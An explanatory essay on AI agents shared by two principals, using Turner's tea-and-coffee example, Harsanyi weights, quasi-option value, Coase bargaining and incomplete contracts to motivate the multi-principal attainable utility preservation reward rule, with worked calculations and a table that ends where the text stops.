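# Renegotiation between principals who share an AI agent: how keeping options open preserves gains from trade

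## One agent, two principals: why a deal struck once closes off options

Several people or organisations can share one AI agent. A family may own a household robot, a team may give its routine work to one software assistant, and two companies may pay for a single system that guards both their networks. The people or organisations an agent acts for are its principals, a term AI researchers borrowed from economics. Two principals with different wishes have to agree on what their agent should do, and they may want to change that agreement later, for example because one of them has become richer or wants something different. A renegotiation is a later change to the deal that every principal accepts. But an agent that follows the first deal exactly will often have taken irreversible actions before the principals renegotiate, ruling out some outcomes they could otherwise have traded over.

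Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, presented this argument in a talk at the 2021 workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Andrew Critch, who had already published on shared agents, had prompted him to flesh out the idea. The first half of the talk covered Turner's earlier work on training a single agent to avoid side effects. The second half extended that work to an agent with several principals and proposed a reward rule for it. Turner said he had spent under 20 hours on the idea, spread over a few weeks. He had hardly thought about cases with more than two principals, and he did not plan to take the work further himself. The argument is therefore only a sketch, but it rests on much older theory, and its central example is small enough to check by hand.

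### Agents that already have several principals

Definitions of "principal" differ a little. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different owners, defines a principal as an entity that an agent acts for and is accountable to, whether a person, team, organisation or automated system with delegated authority. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for users whose objectives, instructions, authority or resources an assistant should represent or act upon. The broader definition fits better here, since a principal may well be a company that never writes to the agent. However, *MPAC* addresses a related problem in which each principal has at least one agent of its own, while Turner's argument concerns one agent that answers to two parties.

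In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) had to imagine examples of such agents: office software controlled jointly by a team, domestic robots that belong to a whole family, and a web-based security system shared by several companies or nations. They worried most about nations. Two states that cannot agree on a policy for a joint system may each build their own and race, leaving both less time for safety.

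Coworkers can now share an AI agent. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced conversations in which several people talk to the same assistant, and that November the company opened them to all logged-in users on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that a team can share and use from ChatGPT or Slack.

The models inside these products mostly learned to serve one person at a time. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training format, which puts every human instruction under a single "user" role, and to training on human feedback, which typically reduces people's preferences to one number. The paper tested 26 models on tasks with several users. Nearly all followed instructions less accurately when the users' requests conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell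 from 86 to 62 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol from 94.2 to 86.8. The paper's formal set-up matters more for the theory than these scores do. It describes the agent's task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, within rules about authority and privacy, with weights supplied by somebody outside the system. Turner's agent has the same kind of objective. But the benchmark's priorities are fixed in its design, and the paper leaves more general ways of combining preferences to future work. No current product is known to use the kind of negotiated weight the argument assumes. The tea and coffee agent below is an idealisation, useful because it isolates how a fixed weight affects an agent's choices over time.

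### The tea and coffee agent

The example has one agent, two principals and three states. The agent starts in state TC, where it makes one tea and one coffee per turn. From TC it can move to CC, where it makes two coffees per turn, or to TT, where it makes two teas. It cannot return from CC or TT. The coffee principal values only coffee and the tea principal only tea.

Utility is a number for how much a principal values an outcome. Each coffee is worth 1 to the coffee principal and 0 to the tea principal, and each tea the reverse. Both would rather have a drink now than later, so each turn of delay multiplies a drink's value by the discount factor γ, a number below 1. If γ is 0.9, a coffee next turn is worth 0.9 of a coffee now, a coffee the turn after that is worth 0.81, and one coffee every turn for ever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10. The agent's state at the start of a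 turn determines that turn's drinks, so a move made now first affects the drinks next turn.

A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. Here, policies differ only in whether and when the agent leaves TC, and which state it moves to. The table shows the value of four policies to each principal when γ = 0.9 (own calculation).

| Policy | Coffee principal | Tea principal |
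|---|---|---|
| Move to CC at once | 19 | 1 |
| Wait one turn, then move to CC | 18.1 | 1.9 |
| Stay in TC for good | 10 | 10 |
| Move to TT at once | 1 | 19 |

Suppose that without a deal there is no agent and nobody gets a drink. All four policies then bring gains from trade, meaning that both principals do better than with no deal, although the tea principal gains exactly one cup from an immediate move to CC.

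A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other. Two sensible bargainers should insist on at least this, since otherwise one of them could gain without the other losing. But it is a weak requirement. Every policy in the table meets it, because the agent always makes two drinks per turn and the two totals add up to 20, so one principal can get an extra cup only if the other gets one fewer. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the extreme case: a policy that serves one party and ignores the other can be Pareto-optimal, though no two nations would be expected to sign it. Choosing among the many Pareto-optimal policies therefore requires something more, which in Turner's argument is a weight.

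### Why the deal comes down to a weight

The weight comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that the individuals and the group all rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. He also assumed a condition that links the group's ranking to the individuals' rankings. In the version used in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), a prospect that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good for the group, and better for the group if it is also better for someone. These assumptions imply that the group must rank prospects by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

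It is not obvious why the group's ranking should turn out to be a sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk have an argument for this that needs almost no algebra, and it moves easily from their fruit to tea and coffee. Take two lotteries:

- Heads, both principals get their favourite drink; tails, neither gets anything.
- Heads, only the coffee principal gets a drink; tails, only the tea principal does.

Each principal has an even chance of getting the drink he or she likes in either lottery, so both principals are indifferent between the lotteries, and the group must be too. If the group's value for "nobody gets a drink" is set at zero, the lottery on both-or-neither is worth half the group's value for "both get a drink". The lottery on one-or-the-other is worth half of "coffee only" plus half of "tea only". Since the two lotteries are equally good for the group, "both" must equal "coffee only" plus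 "tea only". The group's value is therefore a sum across people, and the only open question is how much each person's part counts.

A stronger linking condition tells us more about the weights. Pivato's condensed statement of the theorem, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, covers three cases. If the group only has to be indifferent whenever everyone is, some weights could be negative. If it must also rank one prospect at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. If it must favour a prospect that helps someone and hurts nobody, every weight is positive. The weights are unique, up to a common factor, when for each person there is some choice that matters to that person alone.

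Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group already has coherent preferences of its own, which two people sharing a robot may not have. Critch avoids this assumption by starting from the machine's policies. Each policy corresponds to a point on a graph, with the coffee principal's expected utility on one axis and the tea principal's on the other. The agent may also choose between policies by a single lottery, held before it does anything else. A lottery between two policies gives a point on the straight line between them, so the points together fill a convex shape. Pareto-optimal policies lie on its upper-right edge. Each point on that edge has a straight line through it that touches the shape there and leaves the rest of the shape on one side. The slope of the line gives the two weights for which that point maximises the weighted sum of utilities. So every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the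 weighted sum for some pair of weights, and any policy that does so with two positive weights is Pareto-optimal.

For the two drinkers this means that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises, for some θ from 0 to 1,

θ × coffee + (1 − θ) × tea

where "coffee" and "tea" stand for the discounted number of cups. The negotiated weight θ is the share of priority that the deal gives the coffee principal, and the tea principal has the remaining 1 − θ.

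The result holds only if both principals have the same beliefs about how the world works and what the agent will observe. Critch and Russell proved that if the principals' beliefs differ, a fixed θ can leave at least one of them worse off than necessary. The result also requires a fixed unit of utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this unit is arbitrary. If we multiplied the coffee principal's utilities by ten, we would have to divide her weight relative to the tea principal's by ten to describe the same deal. In Turner's example, a cup is worth 1 to whoever likes it, so θ = 1/2 gives a coffee and a tea equal weight.

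### What the weight makes the agent do

Once θ is fixed, the agent only has to compare the value of a turn in each of three states. A turn in TC is worth θ + (1 − θ) = 1, a turn in CC is worth 2θ, and a turn in TT is worth 2(1 − θ). If θ is above 1/2, the agent should move to CC immediately, because each turn spent elsewhere is worth less. If θ is below 1/2, it should move to TT immediately for the same reason. If θ is exactly 1/2, all three states are worth the same, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

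In a deal with θ = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, a turn is worth 1.2 in CC, 1 in TC and 0.8 in TT. The weighted total is 11.8 if the agent moves from TC to CC at once, 11.62 if it waits one turn first, 10 if it stays in TC for good, and 8.2 if it moves to TT (own calculation). The agent therefore moves to CC at once and makes tea only once more.

A weight of 0.6 gives the coffee principal every cup after the first turn, rather than six cups in ten. Moving θ from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the coffee principal's total from 1 to 19 and lowers the tea principal's from 19 to 1. This happens because the two totals always add up to 20, so all the policies lie on one straight line. Maximising a weighted sum along that line leads to one end or the other, unless the weights match the line's slope exactly.

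Turner's claim that negotiated policies *usually* destroy option value in this setting depends on the assumption that two coffees in one turn are worth exactly twice as much as one. If a second cup of either drink adds less, so that two cups are worth √2, or about 1.41, then a turn in CC is worth 1.41θ and the agent stays in TC for every θ between roughly 0.29 and 0.71 (own calculation). It still specialises under lopsided deals, but an evenly balanced deal now keeps both drinks available with no special instruction. Specialists may also be more productive, which would make TC less attractive. If CC gave 2.5 coffees per turn and TT 2.5 teas, with each cup again worth 1, no value of θ would keep the agent in TC (own calculation). The knife-edge at 1/2 therefore depends on the particular numbers in this example. In other cases too, a fixed weight applies only to output and gives no value to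 keeping TC available.

A tea principal who understands that θ = 0.6 means he will only ever get one cup of tea might still accept the deal if the alternative is no agent at all, or if the coffee principal pays him money or gives way on some other task. Critch notes that his weights do not account for each party's best alternative to an agreement, and that a Pareto-optimal policy may leave one party below it. Two principals who both insist on a fair number of expected drinks will end up at θ = 1/2, because in this example no other weight can deliver anything between the two ends of the line. At θ = 1/2 the agent loses nothing by staying in TC, but its objective gives it no reason to stay, so it may move to CC instead. I would not rely heavily on this result, since it also depends on the line being straight, but it does mean that the danger is not confined to lopsided deals.

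### Why a one-off deal loses nothing

An agent that specialises does no harm if the two principals will never make another deal. Suppose that instead of the agent staying in TC for good, a coin toss before the start decides whether it moves at once to CC (heads) or TT (tails). With γ = 0.9, the coffee principal gets 19 or 1 with equal chances, so its expected utility is 10. The tea principal's expected utility is also 10, and staying in TC gives each of them 10 as well. Neither principal has reason to prefer TC beforehand, even though the toss will leave one far better off than the other and the loser may resent it, because the utilities in the example are expected utilities and already include each principal's attitude to risk.

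The principals can reach the other divisions by using a biased coin. For example, a coin that sends the agent to CC two times in three gives the coffee principal an expected 13 and the tea principal an expected 7 (own calculation). The principals can therefore get everything TC could offer them in expectation from an agent that gives up TC in its first turn.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice available until more is known. In a one-off deal, the principals will learn nothing more that bears on the choice, and nobody will return to make it, so keeping the option open is worth nothing. Turner granted this in the talk, saying that specialisation might be acceptable if the principals deal with each other only once.

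Keeping the option open loses weighted utility whenever θ differs from 1/2, because the better of the two specialised states beats TC by |2θ − 1| per turn. At θ = 0.6 the loss is 0.2 per turn, or 1.8 over the whole future, discounted and counted from the next turn. Staying in TC wastes no drinks. On the same discounted count, the coffee principal gets 9 fewer and the tea principal 9 more, and the loss appears only because the deal weights her cups at 0.6 and his at 0.4. It is still a real loss by the terms they agreed on, and an agent that stayed in TC out of general caution would be breaking those terms for no benefit.

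### What can change after the deal

All of this assumes that the principals choose a policy and then leave. Critch and Russell noted that principals usually go on living in the world their agent acts in, and often keep some control over it, but left both facts for later work to model. Turner starts from this limitation, observing that interactions are rarely one-off because principals gain resources and change their minds about what they want.

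The simpler case is a change in what the principals want. Suppose the agent has gone to CC, and a doctor then tells the coffee principal to switch to tea. The agent keeps making two coffees per turn that neither principal will drink, and no new agreement can make it produce any tea. If it had stayed in TC, it could now move to TT and make two teas per turn for them to divide.

The principals can miss out on a trade even if their tastes stay the same, because what they own may change. The tea principal may acquire something the coffee principal badly wants, and he may be willing to trade it for tea. An agent in TC can still supply that tea, but an agent in CC cannot, which leaves the coffee principal with nothing to offer him through the agent.

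## How later trades make use of options the agent kept open

Turner quantified this missed trade with a small game that the two principals play with each other while the agent makes their drinks. The tea principal may get a gem that is worth nothing to him and 1,000 to the coffee principal, on a scale where a cup of coffee is worth 1. Turner did not specify the probability of this. We assume here that the gem appears in turn 1 with probability q = 0.1, counting the present turn as turn 0, and otherwise never appears.

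### The gem game

Turner solves this with a deal that covers both the drinks and the gem. The agent stays in TC for its first turn. If the gem appears, the tea principal gives it to the coffee principal, and she lets him reprogram the agent to make tea. If no gem appears, she directs the agent to make coffee.

The agent is then still in TC in turn 1, when the principals find out about the gem, and its next move affects the drinks from turn 2 onwards. With γ = 0.9, the coffee principal gets a coffee in turn 0 and another in turn 1, worth 1.9 together. Nine times in ten there is no gem, and she gets two coffees per turn from turn 2 onwards, worth 16.2 today. One time in ten she gets no more coffee but has the gem, worth 900 after one turn's discount. Her total is

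1.9 + 0.9 × 16.2 + 0.1 × 900 = 106.48

The tea principal also gets 1.9 from the first two turns and a one-in-ten chance of all the later tea, for an expected total of 3.52. The table compares this deal with two that ignore the gem (own calculation).

| Plan | Coffee principal | Tea principal |
|---|---|---|
| Move to CC at once | 19 | 1 |
| Wait one turn, then move to CC whatever happens | 18.1 | 1.9 |
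| Wait one turn, trade if the gem appears, otherwise move to CC | 106.48 | 3.52 |

Both principals do better by waiting and trading than by letting the agent specialise at once. If no gem appears, the coffee principal loses 0.9 by waiting. If one does, she gains 900 and gives up 16.2 in coffee. She therefore gains on average from waiting once q, the probability of a gem, exceeds about 0.001. The tea principal gains at any q, because an extra turn in TC gives him an extra cup.

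These figures depend heavily on the gem's enormous value, but waiting would still be worthwhile for a much smaller prize. At q = 0.1, waiting is better for the coffee principal if the gem is worth more than 28 coffees to her (own calculation). This threshold assumes she gives up the agent permanently in exchange for the gem, which is the most she could offer. The tea principal has no use for the gem and should accept far less, perhaps a few turns of tea. If he accepted almost nothing, the threshold would fall to 10 coffees.

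With θ = 0.6, an agent that counts only drinks will still move to CC at once, for a weighted total of 11.8. If it applied the same weights to everything the principals care about, including the gem, waiting and then trading would score about 65.3 (own calculation). So the negotiated weight does not by itself prevent the trade. The agent errs because it counts only what it produces, not what the principals might do with each other. To choose correctly, it would have to solve the joint game, which combines its own task and the principals' dealings into a single problem.

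### What the coffee principal can pay with

The tea principal must also be unwilling to give the gem away. This assumption is slightly odd, since he gets nothing from keeping it. If he did give it away, the coffee principal would have no reason to wait, because she could have the agent specialise at once and expect 109, more than she gets by waiting.

The game also gives her nothing else to pay with. If she had money that both principals valued equally, she could send the agent to CC immediately and buy the gem with cash if it appeared. The two principals' utilities add up to 110 under this plan, the same as under waiting and trading (own calculation). Keeping TC open adds nothing to the total in this case, because it only gives her a means of payment, which she already has.

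The lesson of the gem game therefore applies much less widely. Two companies that share a security system can pay each other for almost anything, but siblings who share a household robot might find payment awkward, and two government departments might not be allowed to pay each other at all. For them, the agent's future work may be the only thing one side can offer the other, and an agent that specialises early uses it up.

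### A change of mind needs no trade

The other kind of change does not depend on how anyone pays. Suppose there is no gem, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the coffee principal will come to prefer tea in turn 1. If she does, coffee will be worth nothing to her and a cup of tea will be worth 1.

If the agent moves to CC at once, she gets one coffee in turn 0, then a stream of coffee worth 18 that she has only a 90 per cent chance of still wanting, for an expected total of 17.2. If the agent waits, it can make whichever drink she turns out to like, and she gets 18.1 if her priority under the deal carries over to tea. Waiting is better for her whenever the chance that her taste changes exceeds 5 per cent (own calculation).

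The proviso matters because the tea principal also wants that tea. If they split the tea equally after she changes her mind, waiting gives her 17.245, barely more than 17.2, and the break-even chance rises to about 9.5 per cent. But waiting raises the principals' combined expected total from 18.2 to 19.91 however they share the tea (own calculation).

In this case money cannot make up for an early move, because no payment between the principals will get tea out of an agent stuck in CC. The change of mind is therefore a better argument than the gem for keeping options open, even though its numbers are far less dramatic. It also requires no bargaining, since somebody only has to give the agent a new objective, from which it computes a new policy.

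### The value of waiting to find out

Economists worked out the general principle in the 1970s while studying land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects that permanently alter a natural area whose future value is unknown. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers identified an extra benefit of waiting, which Arrow and Fisher named quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Quasi-option value is the precise form of the option value in the tea and coffee example.

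Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduced the model to two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period the planner learns what the land is worth in each use, and if it is still undeveloped, can choose again. Writing E for an expected value, the future benefit of undeveloped land is

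E[max(benefit if preserved, benefit if developed)]

since the planner will see both numbers before picking the larger. A planner who forgets that this news is coming will instead work out the expected benefit of each use and commit to the better one:

max(E[benefit if preserved], E[benefit if developed])

Option value is the first quantity minus the second. It cannot be negative, because a planner who gets the news can always ignore it and do what they would have done without it. Fisher admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had still used the second quantity.

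The same subtraction works for the coffee principal who may change her mind. From turn 2 onwards, an agent that waits for the news gives her 16.2 whichever drink she prefers. Without the news, the agent would pick coffee, which is worth 0.9 × 16.2 = 14.58, so the option value is 1.62. Waiting loses her 0.72 in turn 1, because two coffees she will probably want are worth more than one drink she will certainly want. The net gain from waiting is 0.9, which matches the gap between 18.1 and 17.2 (own calculation).

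An agent that assumed nobody would learn anything in turn 1 would make the opposite decision. It would value waiting at 1.9 + 14.58 = 16.48 and moving at once at 17.2, so it would move. It might be right about the 10 per cent chance and still choose badly, because it overlooked that it could act on what was learned.

None of this depends on the principal disliking risk. Fisher allowed benefits to be measured in money for this reason, and Henry's result also covers decision makers who are indifferent to risk. A positive option value does not always justify waiting. With a 3 per cent chance of a change of mind, the option is worth about 0.49 but waiting loses about 0.85, so the agent should specialise (own calculation).

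*Metis AI*, a 2026 paper on tasks that resist automation, applies this theory to AI systems. It argues that standard expected-value optimisation will systematically undervalue flexibility because it treats a decision as a one-shot calculation. This diagnosis is slightly off, because Fisher's correct rule is itself an expected-value calculation, and an agent that maximised expected value over the whole joint game would wait in TC without any special instruction. An agent undervalues flexibility when its model ends with the first deal. The tea and coffee agent has such a model, so the criticism does apply to it.

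The theory also assumes that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) pointed out about Arrow and Fisher's model in *Quasi-Option Value*. The gem fits this assumption well, since what the agent brews doesn't affect whether the tea principal finds it. A change of taste may not fit, because the coffee principal might discover that she is tired of coffee only after a month of two cups per turn. An agent that held back in TC would then delay the discovery it was waiting for.

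Economists have since tested when the principle holds. The original results cover choices that are all-or-nothing or have benefits that add up, and the drinks example has both features. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to swap benefits now for benefits later. Such a person may not accept less today in exchange for a better choice tomorrow. *The irreversibility effect and agency conflicts* (2013) finds that the effect arises in more circumstances when the principal and the agent have conflicting interests. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) had people make a portfolio decision and then an investment decision. Their results strongly supported Henry's prediction that someone who expects better information later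 will commit less today.

### Why bargaining cannot repair an irreversible move

One objection is that the agent's first moves may not matter if the principals can bargain again later, since both sides can gain from changing a bad arrangement. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) is the classic source for this argument.

Coase imagined a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farm. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year and three destroy 6. The crops are worth $1 a ton, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, keeping that steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to remove the steer, so he gives up the same $3 by keeping it. He therefore keeps the same number of cattle under either law, although each law favours a different party. Coase concluded that when bargaining costs nothing, the parties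 always rearrange their rights if this raises the value of production, whoever held the rights at the start.

Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser can make the herd larger or smaller, but the tea and coffee agent cannot leave CC, where it only makes coffee. The principals can transfer the right to direct the agent as often as they like, free of charge, yet the tea principal has no use for that right.

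An early move to CC need not prevent a later trade if the agent can go back. Suppose the agent moves to CC at once but can return to TC in one turn. If the gem appears in turn 1, the principals trade, and the agent goes back to TC for turn 2 and reaches TT for turn 3. The coffee principal expects 107.46 and the tea principal 2.54 (own calculation). The tea principal misses some tea while the agent retraces its steps. The coffee principal does slightly better than the 106.48 she would get from waiting, because she gets extra coffee in the meantime.

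The result is the same when the coffee principal may change her mind. If the agent can reverse the move to CC, moving at once gives her 18.74 and waiting gives her 18.1, again assuming that she gets all the tea if her taste changes (own calculation). If it can't, moving at once gives her 17.2 and waiting still gives her 18.1. An agent that can easily undo its moves should generally act at once and let the principals correct it. Waiting is worthwhile only when the move would be permanent or very slow to reverse.

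Coase's argument also requires each side to have something to offer, as his farmer has dollars. In the gem game, the coffee principal can offer only her control of the agent, which she has because the deal favoured her. Suppose the deal were reversed, so that θ = 0.4 and the agent is heading for TT. The tea principal then gets the tea anyway, so if he finds the gem, she has nothing he wants. He keeps the gem, and the 1,000 it would be worth to her is lost. The starting allocation therefore affects the outcome here, even when bargaining is free.

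Coase called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption. People have to find each other, explain what they want, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side is keeping to it, and the costs of doing so are often high enough to prevent a trade. These costs make an open option less valuable to the principals. If a new agreement cost the coffee principal more than she would gain from the gem, the agent might as well have specialised.

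### Why the first deal does not cover everything

If the principals know about the possible gem, they could agree in the first contract that the agent will stay in TC for one extra turn whatever happens, and that the tea principal will hand over the gem if he gets it. The coffee principal would then expect 108.1 and the tea principal 1.9 (own calculation). Both do better than if the agent specialised at once with no agreement about the gem, and they don't have to renegotiate, provided the tea principal keeps his word.

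Economists call an agreement that covers every possible circumstance a complete contingent contract. Principals who had one would never need to renegotiate, so the case for keeping options open depends on their being unable to write one.

Turner argued that an agent could not simply solve the joint game because doing so takes too much computation and requires somebody to specify too much beforehand. The agent would need to know how likely the gem is, what it is worth to each principal, and how they will bargain over it. It would also need predictions that change with its own plan, which Turner called policy-conditioned beliefs. A tea principal who sees the agent heading for CC will not trade, so the agent cannot estimate the chance of a trade first and choose its policy afterwards. The gem is also only one possible event. Ten events that may or may not happen give 1,024 combinations, even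 before considering their timing.

Human contracts have the same problem. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, observed that parties often cannot specify every relevant contingency. Sometimes they cannot describe an event precisely enough for a court to verify later that it happened. For example, a clause that applies if the coffee principal "comes to prefer tea" depends on something only she can observe, and she might claim it falsely to gain an advantage. Moore and Hart noted that the parties can partly make up for such gaps by including in the contract a procedure for revising its terms.

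Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, applied this analysis to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They compared the reward function that a designer gives an AI system with a contract that an employer gives a worker. Designers leave gaps in rewards for much the same reasons that lawyers leave them in contracts. They fail to think of some circumstances, decide that others are not worth the effort, and have no way to implement the rest. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about language models, where designers also have difficulty translating complex human values into rewards.

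Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that parties who expect to learn more may deliberately leave a term open and plan to renegotiate it, even when they could settle it now. This is the contractual counterpart of quasi-option value. Parties may also keep quiet about a contingency for strategic reasons, because raising it can reveal something that worsens their terms. For example, the coffee principal could get worse terms if she revealed at the signing that she would give up almost anything for a gem.

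An incomplete first deal still affects later bargaining. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result from contract theory that the terms of the first contract are the starting point for bargaining over the next. In their discussion the AI system is one of the bargainers, but the point applies equally to two principals. Suppose the first deal keeps the agent in TC unless both principals agree to a change, instead of letting the coffee principal send it to CC when no gem appears. If they still swap the gem for control of the agent, she expects 99.19 and he expects 10.81 (own calculation). The total is still 110, but the tea principal gets about three times as much as under Turner's deal because the agent stays in TC when they fail to agree.

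Two principals who leave the future open should still settle what the agent does in the meantime. They may also want to make some terms non-renegotiable, since a party who expects the other to capture the returns through renegotiation may refuse to invest, as AI agents did in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). In the gem game, neither principal has to invest, because the gem turns up on its own and the agent only has to remain able to make tea.

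## A reward rule that makes the agent act as if renegotiation will come

Principals still have to give their agent an objective when they cannot write a complete contract and the agent cannot solve the joint game. Turner proposed leaving the principals' dealings out of the objective and rewarding the agent for remaining useful to each of them. He called this multi-principal attainable utility preservation (MP-AUP). The agent needs no information about gems or doctors, and it acts as if a renegotiation will come, whatever the cause.

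The name refers to attainable utility preservation (AUP), Turner's earlier training method, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals. In *Conservative Agency with Multiple Stakeholders* (2021), the published version of the talk, he describes AUP as a method for one designer and one agent, and MP-AUP as his "first stab" at the case with several principals.

### What the agent's reward contains

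The MP-AUP reward for a state has two terms. The mixture term is the objective from the first deal, which is θ times the coffee the agent makes in that state plus (1 − θ) times the tea. The option term depends on each principal's attainable utility, V*, which is the highest discounted utility the agent could still produce for that principal from that state, including the current turn, if it worked for nobody else.

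The table shows the attainable utilities in the drinks example when γ = 0.9 (own calculation).

| State | For the coffee principal, V*_c | For the tea principal, V*_t |
|---|---|---|
| TC | 19 | 19 |
| CC | 20 | 0 |
| TT | 0 | 20 |

Moving from TC to CC raises the coffee principal's attainable utility by one cup and cuts the tea principal's from 19 to 0. The option term therefore gives the agent a reason to stay in TC, which the negotiated weight alone did not.

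The strength of that reason depends on the size of the option term relative to the mixture term. Turner motivated MP-AUP with a related problem whose set-up determines this ratio, and the calculations below use that problem's coefficients.

### An agent that learns its objective late

The related problem is an assistance game, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes as a game where a human and an AI assistant work towards a shared reward, but the assistant cannot observe the parameters that define it. In Turner's version, the true objective is coffee with probability θ and tea with probability 1 − θ. Each turn, the agent learns which it is with probability p. Once it knows, it should pursue only that objective, but deciding what to do until then is difficult.

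Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, solved a general form of this problem, which they call a delayed specification assistance game. In one of their examples, the staff of an empty restaurant do not know what the first customer will order, so they should prepare in a way that suits many likely orders.

The reward on Turner's slides follows from counting what the agent can expect in each turn. Call the present turn 0, and suppose the agent can learn the objective from turn 1 onwards. In any later turn i, when the agent is in some state s, its position is one of these:

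- It still does not know the objective. This has probability (1 − p)^i. The turn's drinks are then worth θu_c(s) + (1 − θ)u_t(s) on average, where u_c and u_t are the coffee and tea made in that state.
- It learns the objective in exactly that turn. This has probability p(1 − p)^(i − 1). From then on it does as well as the true objective allows, which is worth θV*_c(s) + (1 − θ)V*_t(s) on average.
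- It learned the objective earlier. The attainable utility at that earlier turn already includes everything the agent does now, so there is nothing to add.

Discounting multiplies each amount by γ^i. If we take out the common factor (1 − p)^i γ^i, the drinks keep a coefficient of 1 and the attainable utilities get a coefficient of p/(1 − p). Before it learns the objective, the agent should therefore behave as though it received the reward

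R(s) = θu_c(s) + (1 − θ)u_t(s) + [p/(1 − p)] × [θV*_c(s) + (1 − θ)V*_t(s)]

in every turn, with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ instead of γ. The lower discount factor does not make the agent less patient. It reflects the growing chance that the agent will have new instructions by then, and the option term covers that case.

With θ = 0.6, p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the coefficient p/(1 − p) is 1/9. The reward is 1 + 19/9 = 3.11 in TC, 2.53 in CC and 1.69 in TT, so the agent stays where it is instead of moving to CC immediately. The expected value in the assistance game is 14.26 if the agent stays until it learns the objective and 11.8 if it moves to CC immediately (own calculation).

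The gap comes from the same subtraction that Fisher used for undeveloped land. The option term averages the values of the best coffee future and the best tea future, which gives 19 in TC. An agent that never expects to learn anything can only choose the best future for the average objective, which is worth 11.8. The difference, 7.2, is the value of learning the objective immediately, while still in TC.

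### Why a constant probability simplifies the planning

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli proved two results about these games. Theorem 2.7 applies whatever the probabilities of learning the objective at different times. It splits the agent's expected total into the reward it collects before it learns the objective, judged by the average of the possible objectives, and the discounted utility it can still attain from the state it is in when it learns the objective. The theorem expresses this second part using POWER, the agent's average ability to achieve the possible objectives from a given state, leaving out the current turn. If the agent never learns the objective, it can do no better than maximise the average objective, which brings back the fixed-weight agent that specialises. If it learns the objective at the very start, it has nothing to decide beforehand.

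In between, the best action can depend on how soon the agent will learn the objective. Suppose θ = 0.6 and the agent knows exactly when that will happen. It should stay in TC if the wait is at most 15 turns. Otherwise it should move to CC immediately, because waiting would lose more than the information is worth (own calculation). Such an agent must track time as well as its state.

If p is the same in every turn, time stops mattering. An agent that has waited 50 turns without news faces exactly the same prospects as one that has just started, so its best action depends only on its current state. Theorem 2.9 says that in this case the agent can find its best policy by solving an ordinary planning problem with the reward

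(1 − p) × average reward + p × average attainable utility

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. This is the reward on Turner's slides multiplied by 1 − p, which changes no decision. Turner and colleagues point out that planning with hidden information is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast on large problems, whereas efficient methods exist when the planner can see everything relevant.

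This comparison makes the improvement look larger than it is. The delayed game is much easier than the worst problems with hidden information, because the agent learns either everything or nothing. If the agent knew the date, it could plan backwards from it. The actual benefit of a constant p is that the designer doesn't have to specify a timetable and can set the rule with one number. If the principals expect to revisit their deal about once every ten turns, p is 0.1. Turner and colleagues justify using a constant probability by showing that it adds the fewest assumptions when only the average wait is known.

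For the two drinkers, the agent has to solve three ordinary planning problems: one for each principal's attainable utility and one for the combined reward. This is far less work than solving the joint game.

A similar method already existed for agents with a single designer. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) had the agent imagine on each turn, with probability 1 − γ, that a new task arrives. The task was to reach a state drawn at random from those the agent might have to reach, and they rewarded the agent for how quickly it could get there. Turner and colleagues describe this as approximately a special case of Theorem 2.9.

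### How lopsided a deal the rule can handle

Turner said that MP-AUP gets the agent to stay put in this example until somebody corrects it. With the coefficients above, that is true only if the deal is balanced enough. The agent stays in TC as long as the larger of θ and 1 − θ is at most

[(1 − p)(1 − γ) + p(1 + γ)] / (2[(1 − p)(1 − γ) + p])

which is the weight at which TC and the better specialised state give the same reward (own calculation). The table shows what this means when γ = 0.9.

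| Probability of redirection per turn (p) | Average wait | Agent stays in TC if θ is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 turns | 0.46 and 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 10 turns | 0.26 and 0.74 |
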